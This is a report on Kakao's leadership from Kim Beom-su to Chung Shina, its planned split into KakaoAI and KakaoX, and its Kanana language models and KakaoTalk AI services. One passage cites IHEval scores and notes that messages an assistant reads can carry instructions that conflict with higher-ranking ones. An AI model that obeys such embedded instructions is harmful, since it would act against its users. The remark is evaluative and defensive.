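# Kakao's leadership and AI strategy from Kim Beom-su to Chung Shina

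## Who runs Kakao and how it reorganized for AI

Kakao Corp. is a South Korean internet company based on the island of Jeju. It runs KakaoTalk, a messaging app that launched in March 2010 and now has nearly 50 million users in the country. The company has also built or bought a bank, a payments service, a taxi-hailing business, a pop-music agency and a web-comics publisher. Group revenue passed 8 trillion won (about $6 billion) for the first time in 2025. Kim Beom-su, also known as Brian Kim, founded Kakao and remains its largest shareholder. Chung Shina has been chief executive since March 2024 and has justified most of her changes to the company's structure by the need to move faster in AI.

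This report uses four technical terms. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write, summarize and answer questions. A parameter is a number inside the model that training adjusts, and the number of parameters, often in the billions, is a rough measure of the model's size. An AI agent carries out tasks, such as booking a table or buying a present, as well as answering questions. An on-device model is small enough to run on a phone without sending the user's request to a server.

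### From Kim Beom-su to Chung Shina

In 1998 Kim started Hangame, an online gaming portal. It merged with the search company Naver in 2000, and he stayed with the combined business until 2007. He had meanwhile founded the start-up that released KakaoTalk in 2010 and merged with Daum, one of South Korea's big web portals, in 2014. From 2015 Kim left the daily running of Kakao to professional chief executives. The first was Rim Ji-hoon, followed by Yeo Min-soo and Joh Su-yong jointly in March 2018 and Namkoong Whon in early 2022. Hong Eun-taek joined Namkoong as co-chief executive in July 2022 and became sole chief executive that October, when Namkoong resigned after a data-centre fire knocked out Kakao's services.

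Hong's time in charge ended in a crisis that brought Kim, the founder, back. In February and March 2023 Kakao bought a large stake in SM Entertainment, a K-pop agency, against a rival bid from another agency, Hybe. The financial regulator then raided Kakao's offices, suspecting the company of manipulating SM's share price. The Asia Business Daily's *The Biggest Crisis Since Founding* reported that by December prosecutors were investigating and a whistleblower inside the group was complaining of reckless management. Kim, then head of the Future Initiative Center, became chair of a new Management Innovation Committee. On 11 December 2023 he met the staff for the first time in two years and ten months. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Kim Beom-su*, he told them that Kakao had to "discard the inertia of the past 10 years" and redesign itself from the ground up.

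Chung already worked within the group as head of Kakao Ventures, its venture-capital arm. The Asia Business Daily credited her with investments in numerous health-care and AI start-ups there. She joined the parent company's board as a non-executive director in March 2023 (Kakao, 2023). In September 2023 she took over the business operations of the CA Council, which coordinates the group's affiliates, and in March 2024 she succeeded Hong as chief executive.

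For some months she and Kim led the group together as co-chairs of the CA Council. That arrangement broke down on 23 July 2024, when the authorities arrested Kim on charges of rigging SM's share price during the bidding. Chung addressed the arrest on the company's behalf, and The Asia Business Daily called the situation unprecedented. The Seoul Southern District Court acquitted Kim on 21 October 2025, in a first-instance verdict that prosecutors could appeal. He did not return to management after the acquittal. As of August 2026, his only remaining title is head of the Future Initiative Center, and he has no seat on the board.

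Shareholders re-elected Chung as a director on 26 March 2026, and the board confirmed her as chief executive until March 2028, according to Kakao (2026). Chung and the chief financial officer, Shin Jong-hwan, were the only insiders on the six-member board.

### Bringing AI into the parent company

Kakao kept its AI research in a separate company, Kakao Brain, until 2024, when it absorbed that work into the parent company. That June it set up a dedicated AI organization called Kanana, a name it also uses for its AI models and several services built on them. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Dedicated Team 'Kanana'* described two parallel units. Kanana X developed services under Lee Sang-ho, who had been Kakao's chief AI officer, and Kanana Alpha developed models under Kim Byung-hak, who had been co-chief executive of Kakao Brain. Both gave up their earlier posts and took the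 title of product owner.

Separate AI units let Kakao's researchers and service teams each work at their own pace, but someone above both had to decide what the models were for. In February 2026 Kakao merged the units into a single AI Studio under Chung, so the chief executive now makes that decision.

Chung was meanwhile shrinking the rest of the group. In August 2024 she defined any business with little relevance to KakaoTalk or AI as non-core, and promised to prune such businesses faster in the second half of that year. The group had 142 affiliates when she took charge of the CA Council's operations in September 2023, 132 when she became chief executive, and 99 in October 2025, according to Kakao (2025). She gave the last figure in an October letter to shareholders, where she also said she planned to reach around 80 by the end of the year. The group ended the year well short of that target,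 with 94 affiliates, down from 147 at one point, as Kakao (2026) reported in its New Year release. That was still a large reduction, of about a third since September 2023.

### The plan to split the company

After these cuts, one board and one chief executive were still responsible for KakaoTalk, a bank, a taxi service and a pop agency. On 21 August 2026, the board approved a plan to split Kakao in two.

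A new company, KakaoAI, will take over KakaoTalk and its advertising, shopping and AI businesses, and Chung will lead it. The existing company will rename itself KakaoX and keep the stakes in the payments, banking, mobility and entertainment affiliates. Its chief executive will be Kim Do-young, head of the group's investment subsidiary, Kakao Investment. The Korea Times' *Kakao to spinoff core biz to strengthen AI capabilities* (2026) reported that the founder would remain the largest shareholder of both companies and keep his current distance from their management.

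Kim Do-young and Chung gave reporters further details on the day of the announcement, which Lee (2026) recorded in *Kakao*. KakaoAI would start with about 2.3 trillion won in cash and about 700 billion won a year in operating earnings before depreciation. KakaoX would have 6.4 trillion won to invest, though 4.1 trillion of that is held by its subsidiaries. Most headquarters employees would move to KakaoAI on unchanged terms. Chung also said that KakaoAI would keep developing its own models.

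Kakao Enterprise, which sells AI and cloud services, will go to KakaoX first, although it seems a natural part of KakaoAI. Edaily attributed this to eligibility requirements for the split. Kakao has not decided whether to move it later. While it remains at KakaoX, KakaoAI will have to do without the group's own AI cloud business or buy from it under contract, since management has said the two companies will deal with each other at market prices.

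KakaoAI's planned first board has seven members. They include Chung, former science minister Lim Hye-sook, former tax service head Kim Dae-ji, and Phil Oh, a former chief technology officer of the telecoms company KT, according to Financial News' *Former Minister and Tax Chief Join Kakao AI's First Board* (2026).

Korean company law offers two ways to split a company. In one, the parent keeps all the shares of the new company, and the parent's shareholders hold it only indirectly. If the parent later lists the new company, outsiders can buy into the most promising part of the business. Kakao has chosen the other, in which every shareholder receives shares in both companies in proportion to their old holding. In September, Shin told small shareholders that, at the ratio then planned, an owner of 100 Kakao shares would get 36 in KakaoAI and 64 in KakaoX, with cash for any fraction of a share,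 according to 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 주주 환원 계획은, 분할 후 주가는 어떻게⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오*.

That ratio, 0.36 to 0.64, came from the book value of each company's share of Kakao's net assets at the end of June 2026, about 2.9 trillion won for KakaoAI and 5.1 trillion for KakaoX. In November Kakao moved another 263.6 billion won to KakaoAI and brought forward the cancellation of some of its own shares. As 정 (2026), in *[IT돋보기] 카카오 인적분할 내년 2월로⋯1500억원 규모 자사주는 조기 소각*, explained, the two changes shifted the ratio to roughly 0.39 to 0.61, so the owner of 100 Kakao shares should now expect about 39 shares in KakaoAI and 61 in KakaoX.

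The split ratio does not shift value from one shareholder to another, because everyone receives shares of both companies in the same proportion. It sets how many shares of each company people get and the reference price from which trading starts. On the first day, the opening price can be anywhere from half to double that reference. Some shareholders have complained that KakaoAI's share of 0.36 is too low for the part of the business that is supposed to grow, but it is close to outside estimates. Securities firms valued Kakao's core business at about 12.6 trillion won out of 34.2 trillion for the whole group, or 37 per cent.

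### Management's case for the split

Management's main argument is that subsidiaries take up too much of its attention. Kim Do-young told the August briefing that 23 of the board's major decisions over the previous five years, about 85 per cent, had concerned subsidiaries, as had 84 per cent of the 32 cases before the internal investment committee in the past year. Lee (2026) reported in *85% of Kakao Board Issues Involve Subsidiaries* that much of this effort went on affiliates that were in difficulty or needed capital or loans. Investors had been pressing Kakao for two or three years to turn consumer AI into a product that earns money, and Kim worried that the company would miss its chance to lead that market.

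If 23 decisions make up 85 per cent, the board took only about 27 major decisions in five years, or five or six a year. The figure counts agenda items, not the hours that Chung or her engineers lost to them. A group with around a hundred affiliates will also send a lot of affiliate business to its board, even if nothing else suffers. When a reporter asked why Kakao needed a split after already simplifying its governance, Kim Do-young said it was difficult to cite specific examples of delayed decisions. The claim that subsidiaries slowed Kakao's AI is plausible, but management has offered little direct evidence for it.

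The second argument is that the market undervalues Kakao. The brokers valued the company at 34.2 trillion won, but its market value averaged 16.8 trillion over the three months before the announcement. They valued the subsidiaries alone at 21.6 trillion, so if their estimates were right, the market was giving KakaoTalk a negative value. Management attributes this to a conglomerate discount, in which investors mark down a company whose parts carry different risks and returns, and expects separate listings to remove the discount. An equally simple explanation is that investors thought the brokers' estimates were too high.

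Investors did not welcome the plan. Kakao's shares fell 7.49 per cent on the day, after a half-hour trading halt, and at one point were down by around 13 per cent. Nam (2026) put the loss at 1.8 trillion won of market value. Lee (2026), in *Seizing the AI Golden Opportunity*, traced part of the reaction to the group's history: Kakao listed its games company and then, in 2021, its bank and its payments company in quick succession, and in 2022 the group's listed companies lost more than 68 trillion won of value in just over seven months. The 2026 plan has a different legal form and gives shareholders direct ownership of both halves, but that history gave them reason to be wary of a split.

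### What the union and small shareholders object to

Kakao's union came out against the split within days. It had already held the first strike in the company's history in June 2026, over performance pay. Its branch head, Seo Seung-wook, argued that Kakao's value had fallen because of failed executive appointments, workplace harassment and favouritism, and that a new corporate structure would fix none of these. *Kakao Union to Hold Rally Tomorrow to Oppose "Spinoff"* (Han, 2026) also reported the complaint that most employees had not been consulted beforehand or told what the split would mean for their jobs. Chung's assurance that terms of employment will stay the same covers only the transfer, and the union is asking what would happen if either company later sold or merged a unit.

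The union also objects to how the group would be controlled. Management says that the two companies will run independently, that KakaoX will not become a holding company, and that the CA Council will close because a parent that no longer combines KakaoTalk with affiliate management doesn't need it. "The disappearance of an organization's name does not mean power disappears," Seo replied, as quoted in Financial News' *Kakao union warns, "You can split the company, but not the responsibility"* (2026). Seo fears that the largest shareholder will keep its influence while responsibility is spread across several legal entities. The union also wants the company to explain why people suspect a succession plan, and it questions whether KakaoBank should sit under an investment company, since the law let Kakao control a bank as an exception for innovative technology firms.

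In September Shin told shareholders that Kim, the founder, would hold the same percentage stake in both new companies as he now holds in Kakao. He also said that Kakao planned neither to convert to a holding company nor to issue shares paid for in kind. The second promise matters more for Kim's control, because such an issue would let a dominant owner swap shares in one of the new companies for a bigger stake in the other. These are statements of present intention, and nothing in the split itself would stop a future board from changing its mind.

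Small shareholders have mostly asked what they would gain from the split. In September, ACT, an online platform where they organize, publicly put questions to Kakao. It did not oppose the split outright, but it doubted that the benefits were large enough and asked for a plan to raise shareholder value, according to 박 (2026) in *카카오 인적분할에 뿔난 소액주주···"조직개편으로도 충분"*. The article's headline includes the objection that an internal reorganization would be enough. Shareholders raised the same doubt at a meeting in Seoul on 20 October. *"기업 가치 높이겠다"···카카오, 인적분할 앞두고 주주 설득 총력* (유, 2026) described it as Kakao's first face-to-face meeting with small shareholders. One of them asked why Kakao had to split at all when shareholders were already putting up with a lower share price.

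Kim Do-young answered that Kakao was now the country's fifteenth-largest business group and that making decisions for the company and its subsidiaries at the same time was inefficient. He denied any plan to sell subsidiaries. Shin denied that Kakao would sell a large block of shares off the market or issue new ones to a chosen investor, and said KakaoAI's cash flow could cover its spending on computing. Asked whether managers would take responsibility if the shares failed to recover, Kim Do-young did not answer directly. He said that shareholders make the final decision on the split and management's job is to carry it out. 정 (2026), in *[일문일답] 인적분할 주총 2개월 앞으로⋯소액주주 설득 나선 카카오 "자회사 매각 無"* also reports that he promised to work with the new boards on a way to tie managers' pay to shareholder value.

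Kakao had promised to buy back and cancel 300 billion won of shares after the split, using gains from selling its stake in Dunamu, a cryptocurrency exchange operator. In November it brought half of the buyback forward, with a purchase of about 1.16 per cent of its shares by 5 February 2027.

### The vote and the moving timetable

That date was once after the shareholder vote and is now a week before it. Kakao has postponed the whole schedule twice, both times because the preliminary review for relisting was taking longer than planned. *카카오, 인적분할 한 번 더 연기…내년 3월 1일 예정* (박, 2026) gives the current dates from Kakao's 8 December 2026 filing.

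| Step | Plan of August 2026 | Revised in November 2026 | Current, from 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder vote | 17 December 2026 | 15 January 2027 | 12 February 2027 |
| Split takes effect | 1 January 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 1 March 2027 |
| New shares start trading | 27 January 2027 | 25 February 2027 | 23 March 2027 |

The record date for voting also moved, from 18 December 2026 to 12 January 2027. A linked reorganization of the investment subsidiaries has been delayed too. 변 (2026) reported in *카카오 인적분할 또 밀렸다…재상장 심사 지연에 3월로* that KakaoX will absorb the last of these subsidiaries on 1 March, the day of the split.

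Approval requires two thirds of the votes cast at the meeting, and those votes must represent at least one third of all issued shares. Small shareholders, about 1.5 million of them at the end of June 2026, own 64.83 per cent of Kakao. They could easily defeat the plan if enough of them voted.

Holders of 54.7 per cent of Kakao's shares took part in the March 2023 annual meeting. At that turnout, the split would need the support of about 36.5 per cent of all shares, and a little over 18 per cent could block it. Kim and his investment company, K Cube Holdings, together hold nearly 24 per cent, so management would need roughly another 13 per cent. The union therefore wants to begin with the National Pension Service, which holds between 6 and 7 per cent and could provide half of that or vote against the split. A contested vote may well draw more small shareholders, which would reduce the weight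 of the founder's block. When asked in October what Kakao would do if it lost, Shin said that management would have to think again, and that whether to try a second time was not an important question for now.

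## The Kanana models and how they are built

If shareholders approve the split, KakaoAI will take over the Kanana language models. *Kanana* (Bak, Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation in February 2025. These models came in three sizes: Nano with 2.1 billion parameters, Essence with 9.8 billion and Flag with 32.5 billion. Kakao wanted them to be strong in Korean and competitive in English while using a fraction of the computing that comparable open models had needed.

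### How Kakao made the first models cheaply

Training a language model is usually estimated to take six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. To reduce that computation, a developer must use less text or train fewer parameters from scratch, and Kakao did both.

The training data consisted of English and Korean web pages, academic papers, encyclopedia articles and code, all from public sources and none from Kakao's own services. The team removed duplicates and obvious junk from the web pages, anonymized personal information in them and used classifiers to select the better ones. A good English classifier already existed, but the team had to train its own Korean classifier to find educational writing. Early versions rejected most pages, so the team retrained it repeatedly, each time adding the educational pages that the previous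 version had found. The final training set contained 3 trillion tokens.

To test the filter, the team trained Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on another 25 billion tokens, half in Korean and half in English. Filtering the Korean half raised the model's score on KMMLU, a multiple-choice exam in Korean, by about 2.2 points. Better English text raised the same score by 0.55 to 0.76 points, a much smaller gain, but one that appeared in all three pairs of runs. Bak and colleagues conclude that knowledge carries over from English to Korean.

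Kakao then used staged pre-training, which turns an untrained network into a working model in two steps, to build one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 26.8 billion. The first step used 2.7 trillion tokens of mixed quality, and the second used 300 billion of the best. Although the second step used only a tenth of the total text, it raised the smaller model's average score on six tests from 46.81 to 57.44. Most of the gain was in code and arithmetic, and English general knowledge hardly changed.

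Kakao then enlarged both models by depth up-scaling, which adds layers to a model that has already been trained. Essence grew from 8 billion to 9.8 billion parameters, and Flag from 26.8 billion to 32.5 billion. After another 200 billion tokens of training, their averages rose by 2.7 and 2.1 points respectively, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the new layers from that of the extra text. Kakao says this approach saved 11 per cent of the cost of training the two larger models from scratch.

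Kakao made Nano from its 8-billion-parameter model by pruning and distillation. In pruning, the team ran a small sample of text through the model to find the internal units that mattered least, then removed them. In distillation, it trained the smaller model to imitate the original's predictions. Kakao did this in steps, from 8 billion parameters to 4.5 billion and then to 2.1 billion, because cutting too much at once damaged the model. Nano averaged 50.06 after training on 300 billion tokens, while a model of the same design trained from scratch on 3 trillion averaged 43.13.

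The paper's compute comparison counts only the training of the smaller model. Running the 8-billion-parameter "teacher" over the same text takes slightly more computing than that training. But the two together use less than a quarter of the computing needed to train Nano from scratch, provided the teacher and the intermediate 4.5-billion-parameter model already exist. Compression also has limits, as the average score had dropped to 36.23 at 635 million parameters.

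Training Flag took about 5.2 × 10²³ operations by the six-operations rule. Bak and colleagues report that this is less than Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B, a model a quarter of the size. The scores below are for the February 2025 base models, before any training to follow instructions.

| Test | Kanana Flag 32.5B | Qwen2.5 32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (English knowledge) | 77.68 | 83.10 | 75.45 | 78.93 |
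| KMMLU (Korean knowledge) | 62.10 | 63.15 | 51.16 | 53.00 |
| HAE-RAE (Korean language and culture) | 90.47 | 75.16 | 69.11 | 76.35 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 70.05 | 82.41 | 74.37 | 81.73 |
| Average of six tests | 69.15 | 71.20 | 64.32 | 68.99 |

Flag's big lead is on HAE-RAE. The paper states that Flag also beats Llama 3.1 70B on MMLU, but the scores it reports are higher for Llama. Kakao next trained the models on 1.2 million instruction examples and on comparisons between better and worse answers. Flag then passed Qwen2.5 on KMMLU, by 64.19 to 59.37, but trailed it by 57.82 to 81.90 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The paper acknowledges the weakness in mathematics. Kakao released only the 2.1-billion-parameter model and kept Essence and Flag in-house.

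### Kanana 1.5 and the move to mixture of experts

In May 2025, Kakao released four open Kanana 1.5 models, including versions with 8 billion and 2.1 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use (Kakao, 2025). The models averaged 1.5 times the performance of their predecessors on coding, mathematics and function calling (operating other software), according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Releases Four Versions of Its Proprietary AI Model 'Kanana 1.5'*.

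Kakao added two more models in July 2025. Kanana-1.5-v-3b reads images as well as text, and had reached 1.6 million downloads on Hugging Face by July 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao's Multimodal AI Model 'Kanana-v' Reaches 1.6 Million Downloads on Hugging Face*. Kanana-1.5-15.7b-a3b introduced the mixture-of-experts design that Kakao has used for its larger models since then.

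A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, whereas a dense model uses all of them. Kanana-2, a mixture-of-experts model that Kakao first released in December 2025, has 48 layers, and all but one each contain 128 small sub-networks called experts. For each token, a router picks the six most suitable experts, and two shared experts process every token. Kakao's model card, *kanana-2-30b-a3b-thinking*, lists 30 billion parameters in total and 3 billion active ones. In a January announcement, Kakao (2026) gives the total as 32 billion, with the same 3 billion active.

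Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Kanana-2 therefore needs about 6 billion operations per token, compared with 60 billion for a dense model with 30 billion parameters. The design doesn't save memory, because the server must still hold all 30 billion parameters, which take up about 60 gigabytes at two bytes each.

Kanana-2 has fewer active parameters than Kakao's dense 32.5-billion-parameter Kanana 1.5 but is not much weaker. Its base version scores 75.44 on MMLU, compared with 76.76 for Kanana 1.5, and is slightly ahead on KMMLU. On tasks that require calls to software tools over several turns, the instruction-trained Kanana-2 scores 35.38, compared with 11.38 for its predecessor. Kanana-2 also covers six languages and tokenizes Korean over 30 per cent more efficiently, which further lowers the cost of each Korean reply.

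In January 2026 Kakao openly released four upgraded versions with an additional training stage for reasoning. During that stage the team trained on older material again so that the model would keep its Korean and general knowledge while it learned new skills. Kakao was also training a much larger model, Kanana-2-155b-a17b, with 155 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Kakao said it matched GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a Chinese open model, on MMLU and other major tests after training on about 40 per cent as much data. Edaily's *카카오, 1550억개 ‘카나나’ 승부수* (2026) reported that the model's training was nearly complete by September, and the headline linked the model to lower running costs and less dependence on outside AI.

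### Small models for phones

Kakao also released smaller text models, with 3 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, in July 2026. It trained the larger model from scratch and then compressed it in steps, as it had done with Nano. Kakao also has a 0.9-billion-parameter version but has not released it openly. The model card for the series, *kanana-2-3b-instruct*, describes the instruction-trained 1.3-billion-parameter model as the one for use on devices.

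Phones have little memory, and a model's working memory grows with the length of the conversation. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, three of every four layers therefore attend to only the last 1,024 tokens. For a text of 32,768 tokens, those layers store about 3 per cent of the data they otherwise would, which cuts the model's total working memory by nearly 73 per cent.

The next table compares Kanana-2 with open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The scores for the 30-billion-parameter size are for the December 2025 release, and those for the 1.3-billion-parameter size are for the July 2026 release.

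| Test | Kanana-2 30B | Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 | Kanana-2 1.3B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 80.80 | 87.13 | 60.37 | 69.01 |
| KMMLU | 67.32 | 67.56 | 42.79 | 41.75 |
| HAE-RAE | 75.57 | 53.41 | 44.89 | 27.84 |
| Mathematics (MATH; MATH-500 for the small models) | 86.26 | 90.96 | 61.40 | 67.80 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 84.47 | 82.62 | 77.63 | 66.91 |
| Tool use over several turns (BFCL-v3) | 35.38 | 38.77 | 5.50 | 6.27 |

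As in 2025, Kanana leads on Korean language and culture and trails on English knowledge and mathematics. Kakao said in January that the upgraded 30-billion-parameter model had overtaken Qwen on multi-turn tool use. The December version built for longer reasoning scored 34.3 on such tasks, well behind Qwen's 53.6.

The lowest row matters most for a company that wants agents on phones. The 1.3-billion model fails about nineteen in twenty of these tasks, and the 3-billion model scores only 17.12. The small models also do poorly on IHEval, which tests whether a model follows the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. The 1.3-billion model scores 27.06, compared with 38.52 for Qwen3.5-2B. An assistant that reads other people's messages needs this ability because a message can contain instructions.

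Both the 30-billion and the small models carry Kakao's own Kanana License instead of Apache 2.0.

### Speech, images and quick decisions

Kanana-o takes in text, images and speech and can answer aloud. It connects a language model to image and speech encoders, which turn pictures and sound into numbers, and to a decoder that produces speech. In August 2026 it scored 94.5 on a Korean test of whether a synthetic voice follows directions such as "read this sadly". *"경상도 사투리로 읽어줘"⋯카카오, AI '카나나-오' 음성 생성 기술 고도화* (정, 2026) reports scores of 91.10 for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts and 95.38 for a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both older products by then.

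Kakao has also developed a version of Kanana-o that runs on the phone. In *카카오, 온디바이스용 '카나나-o' 모델 확보…멀티모달 AI 기술 순차 공개*, 변 (2026) expected it to appear in KakaoTalk's main AI services and reported that Kakao would release its audio encoder by the end of the year. Kakao is still developing Kanana Live, which listens while it speaks and so could interpret a sentence before the speaker has finished it.

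In October 2026 Kakao released two specialized models for embedding text, with 3 billion and 1.3 billion parameters. *카카오, '카나나' 임베딩 모델 공개…개인화 AI 에이전트 개발 활용 가능* (박, 2026) described them as groundwork for personalized agents. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software can use these lists to find a message even when the user doesn't remember its exact words.

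Kakao released Kanana-2-v-decide in November. The model reads text and images and returns a probability, a choice or a score instead of sentences. An agent has to make many small choices, such as which tool to use next, and with a fixed output it doesn't have to parse a paragraph each time. The licence allows commercial use. 전 (2026) reported in *카카오, 문장 대신 확률·점수 내놓는 AI 공개...에이전트 판단 지원* that the model responds within 0.04 seconds on average on one Nvidia H200 chip, which Kakao calls 43 times faster than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Kakao did not say how long the inputs were or how it ran Luna, so the multiple means little. Kakao also reported that its model was the most accurate of those compared on two test sets, one public and one its own, with 15,909 Korean questions.

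These specialized models raise the problem of combining several skills in one model. Developers can merge models by combining their parameters, but the merged model usually loses some ability. Kakao ran into this problem in 2025, when it trained Essence to stick to the documents it was given. Its faithfulness score doubled from 32.63 to 65.33, but its helpfulness score fell from 55.86 to 52.67. Merging the retrained model with the original raised helpfulness to 57.32 but lowered faithfulness to 57.38.

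In a joint paper, Kakao and KAIST, a South Korean science university, address this by preparing for the merge during training. They train each specialist model mainly on its own field and a little on the others, so a mathematics model also learns from some code. They then train the merged model on a mix of data, which they adjust to keep the skills in balance. Jo (2026) reports in *Kakao, KAIST paper on merging AI skills accepted at NeurIPS* that, on five tests with open models, the method had a higher average score than five existing methods and was the only one to stay close to the specialists in every field. Kakao plans to use it in hybrid models such as Kanana-v-4b-hybrid, which should eventually determine how long to reason about a question.

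### The AI Conductor

Kakao's models range from 0.9 to 155 billion parameters, and a system called the AI Conductor chooses among them. It examines each request, picks the models and tools, and decides the order in which to run them. Roh Byung-seok, who leads foundation-model development, explained the system at Kakao's developer conference on 13 October 2026. Requests run on the phone when possible. On the server, small models take repetitive, clear-cut requests, a "frontier" model takes problems that need complex reasoning, and a "flagship" model does most of the remaining work. "What we want to build is not the biggest AI," Roh said, as quoted in *"말하는 중에도 맞장구 척척"…카카오, 사람처럼 대화하는 AI 개발* (안, 2026).

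Kakao aims to cut the cost of running models on its servers by up to 90 per cent. It designed the system so that Kanana Nano, a light model on the phone, would handle about half of all requests, according to Money Today's *50 million Kakaotalk users and "One Person, One AI"*.

Handling half of requests on the phone would not by itself cut server costs by 90 per cent. If requests handled on the phone add no server cost and all others cost the same, the saving equals the share handled on the phone, so a 90 per cent cut requires nine in ten to stay there. If only half do, the other half must cost on average a fifth of what they cost before.

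Cheaper server models could close that gap, depending on the baseline. Suppose the 155-billion model is the frontier tier and the 30-billion model is the flagship. Going by active parameters, a token costs 3/17 as much on the smaller model, or about 18 per cent. If Kakao would otherwise send every request to the 155-billion model, it saves 90 per cent by handling half the requests on phones and sending all but about 3 per cent of the rest to the 30-billion model. If it would otherwise use the 30-billion model for everything, the same arrangement saves less than half. The 90 per cent figure is therefore plausible only against a rather wasteful baseline. Requests simple enough for a phone are probably also shorter than average, which would reduce the saving further.

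### Chung's case for context over benchmark scores

Chung said Kakao needs "a model that can understand my contextual data" more than one that scores 70 or 90 on benchmarks for large models. By context she means details such as whom a user is meeting, where, and what that person likes.

One could test Chung's claim by giving the same everyday requests to a weaker and a stronger model, each with and without the user's context, and counting how often people got what they wanted. If Chung is right, adding context to the weaker model should help more than switching to the stronger one without context. The stronger model with context matters too, because a rival with the same context might use it better. Kakao's model cards and announcements don't include this comparison.

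The usage figures Kakao has given don't show whether context improves the AI's answers. Money Today reports that people who use AI in KakaoTalk spend over 50 per cent more time in the app than those who do not. But heavy KakaoTalk users may be more likely to try the AI, and time in the app is weak evidence of better answers.

The closest evidence is the 2025 experiment with Essence. After training and merging, the 9.8-billion-parameter model reached 91.4 per cent of GPT-4o's score for faithfulness to supplied documents, on a Korean test of 115 items. This suggests that a model of modest size can learn to use documents it is given, but the test documents were not anyone's personal history.

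Kakao states that it used no user data to train Kanana-2, so any information about an individual KakaoTalk user has to be supplied with the request. Project Mosaic is meant to supply it by connecting a user's scattered records and passing each agent only the parts it needs and is allowed to see. The project was still in preparation in October 2026, according to 정 (2026), in *"15년간 세상 연결한 카톡, AI로 확장"⋯카카오, 신규 AI 서비스·대거 공개*.

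Larger models also make better use of long contexts. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long text, the 30-billion base model scores 88.63 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 67.50 for the 3-billion model and 55.72 for the 1.3-billion model. Roh gives privacy as one reason to handle requests on the phone first, but the models small enough to run there make the least use of a long personal history.

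## How Kakao brings AI to users: OpenAI, its own assistants and a state project

In June 2024, three months into the job, Chung told reporters that "the first mover does not necessarily win" in AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year and a half earlier, and Kakao was well behind. The Asia Business Daily's *CEO Jeongsin* reported that she wanted to offer easy services based on people's relationships and promised to launch the first that year. Nearly everyone in South Korea already has KakaoTalk, so Kakao could add AI to the app, whether it built the AI itself or used another company's.

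At the same event, Chung said that Kakao was choosing a site for an AI data centre. By August 2026 she had decided against entering the AI infrastructure business. She told investors that it requires huge upfront spending, that chips quickly become outdated, and that so many companies are adding capacity that lasting profits would be hard to guarantee. Kakao would concentrate on models and consumer services instead (Nam, 2026, *Kakao to focus on AI-based services, not infrastructure*). The decision doesn't rule out a data centre for Kakao's own services, but it leaves Kakao dependent on consumers for a return on its AI spending.

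### ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk

Chung and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a partnership in Seoul on 4 February 2025. OpenAI's models would power Kanana, an assistant app that Kakao was about to release. The companies would also bring OpenAI's technology into KakaoTalk and develop products together, and Kakao would give its employees ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. Kakao (2025) presented the deal as part of its "model orchestration" strategy, which combines its own models with outside ones.

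The Asia Business Daily's *AI Popularization in Korea* described Kakao as a latecomer that needed proven models, and Altman as keen to strengthen OpenAI's position in a market he expected to grow. DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor, had just shaken the industry, and OpenAI was looking for new allies, according to Fortune's *OpenAI partners with one of South Korea's tech giants* (2025).

The first joint product, ChatGPT for Kakao, launched on 28 October 2025. Users open it with a button at the top of KakaoTalk's chat tab and can share its answers in a chat room. Kakao Tools connects ChatGPT to Kakao's services, initially maps, bookings, the gift shop and music streaming. For example, if a user asks for cafés near a station, Kakao Tools uses KakaoMap to show where they are.

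People can sign in with an existing OpenAI account, register with a Kakao account or try the service without logging in. Free users face limits, as they do on ChatGPT itself. Kakao (2025) stated that users decide whether to save their conversations and whether to allow their data to be used for training, and that both Kakao's and OpenAI's privacy policies apply. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Kakao* calls the service a third-party service that the two companies developed together.

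In the announcements of February and October 2025, Kakao disclosed no financial terms and did not say whether its partnership with OpenAI was exclusive. Kakao offered a month's cashback to people who took out a ChatGPT Plus subscription through KakaoTalk, but did not disclose whether it receives a share of the fees. That matters because people can use the same OpenAI account just as easily in ChatGPT's own app. If Kakao earns little from subscriptions, its return has to come from the extra time people spend in KakaoTalk and from what they buy there.

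ChatGPT for Kakao had 8 million users by February 2026 and about 13 million cumulative sign-ups by the end of June. If the February figure also counts sign-ups, new sign-ups slowed from about 2.3 million a month in the first three and a half months to about 1.1 million a month after that.

*Naver, Kakao pivot to platform-based AI agents amid global competition* (Lee, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's own mobile app had 18.76 million monthly users in South Korea in October 2026. That figure includes only people who used the app that month, while the 13 million for ChatGPT for Kakao still includes someone who tried it once in November 2025. The app's monthly users had also grown by 43.8 per cent in a year, an increase of about 5.7 million, while ChatGPT was available inside KakaoTalk. Kakao may have introduced some people to ChatGPT, but it has not kept them from using OpenAI's own app.

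### Kakao's own assistants

Unlike ChatGPT, Kanana in KakaoTalk can start the conversation. It runs on the phone, using Kakao's small Kanana Nano model, and uses the context of a chat to suggest a calendar entry, a booking or a purchase. Kakao began a closed test in October 2025, and Chung gave the results on an earnings call the following February. More than 80 per cent of those invited downloaded the model and started using it, and about 70 per cent continued. In over 60 per cent of the main uses, the assistant had written first, Digital Today reported.

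These are good numbers for a new service, but the testers had applied to take part and were probably more interested in AI than the average KakaoTalk user. Chung took the 60 per cent as proof that the assistant understands what people want, but it may also mean that many testers seldom thought of opening it themselves.

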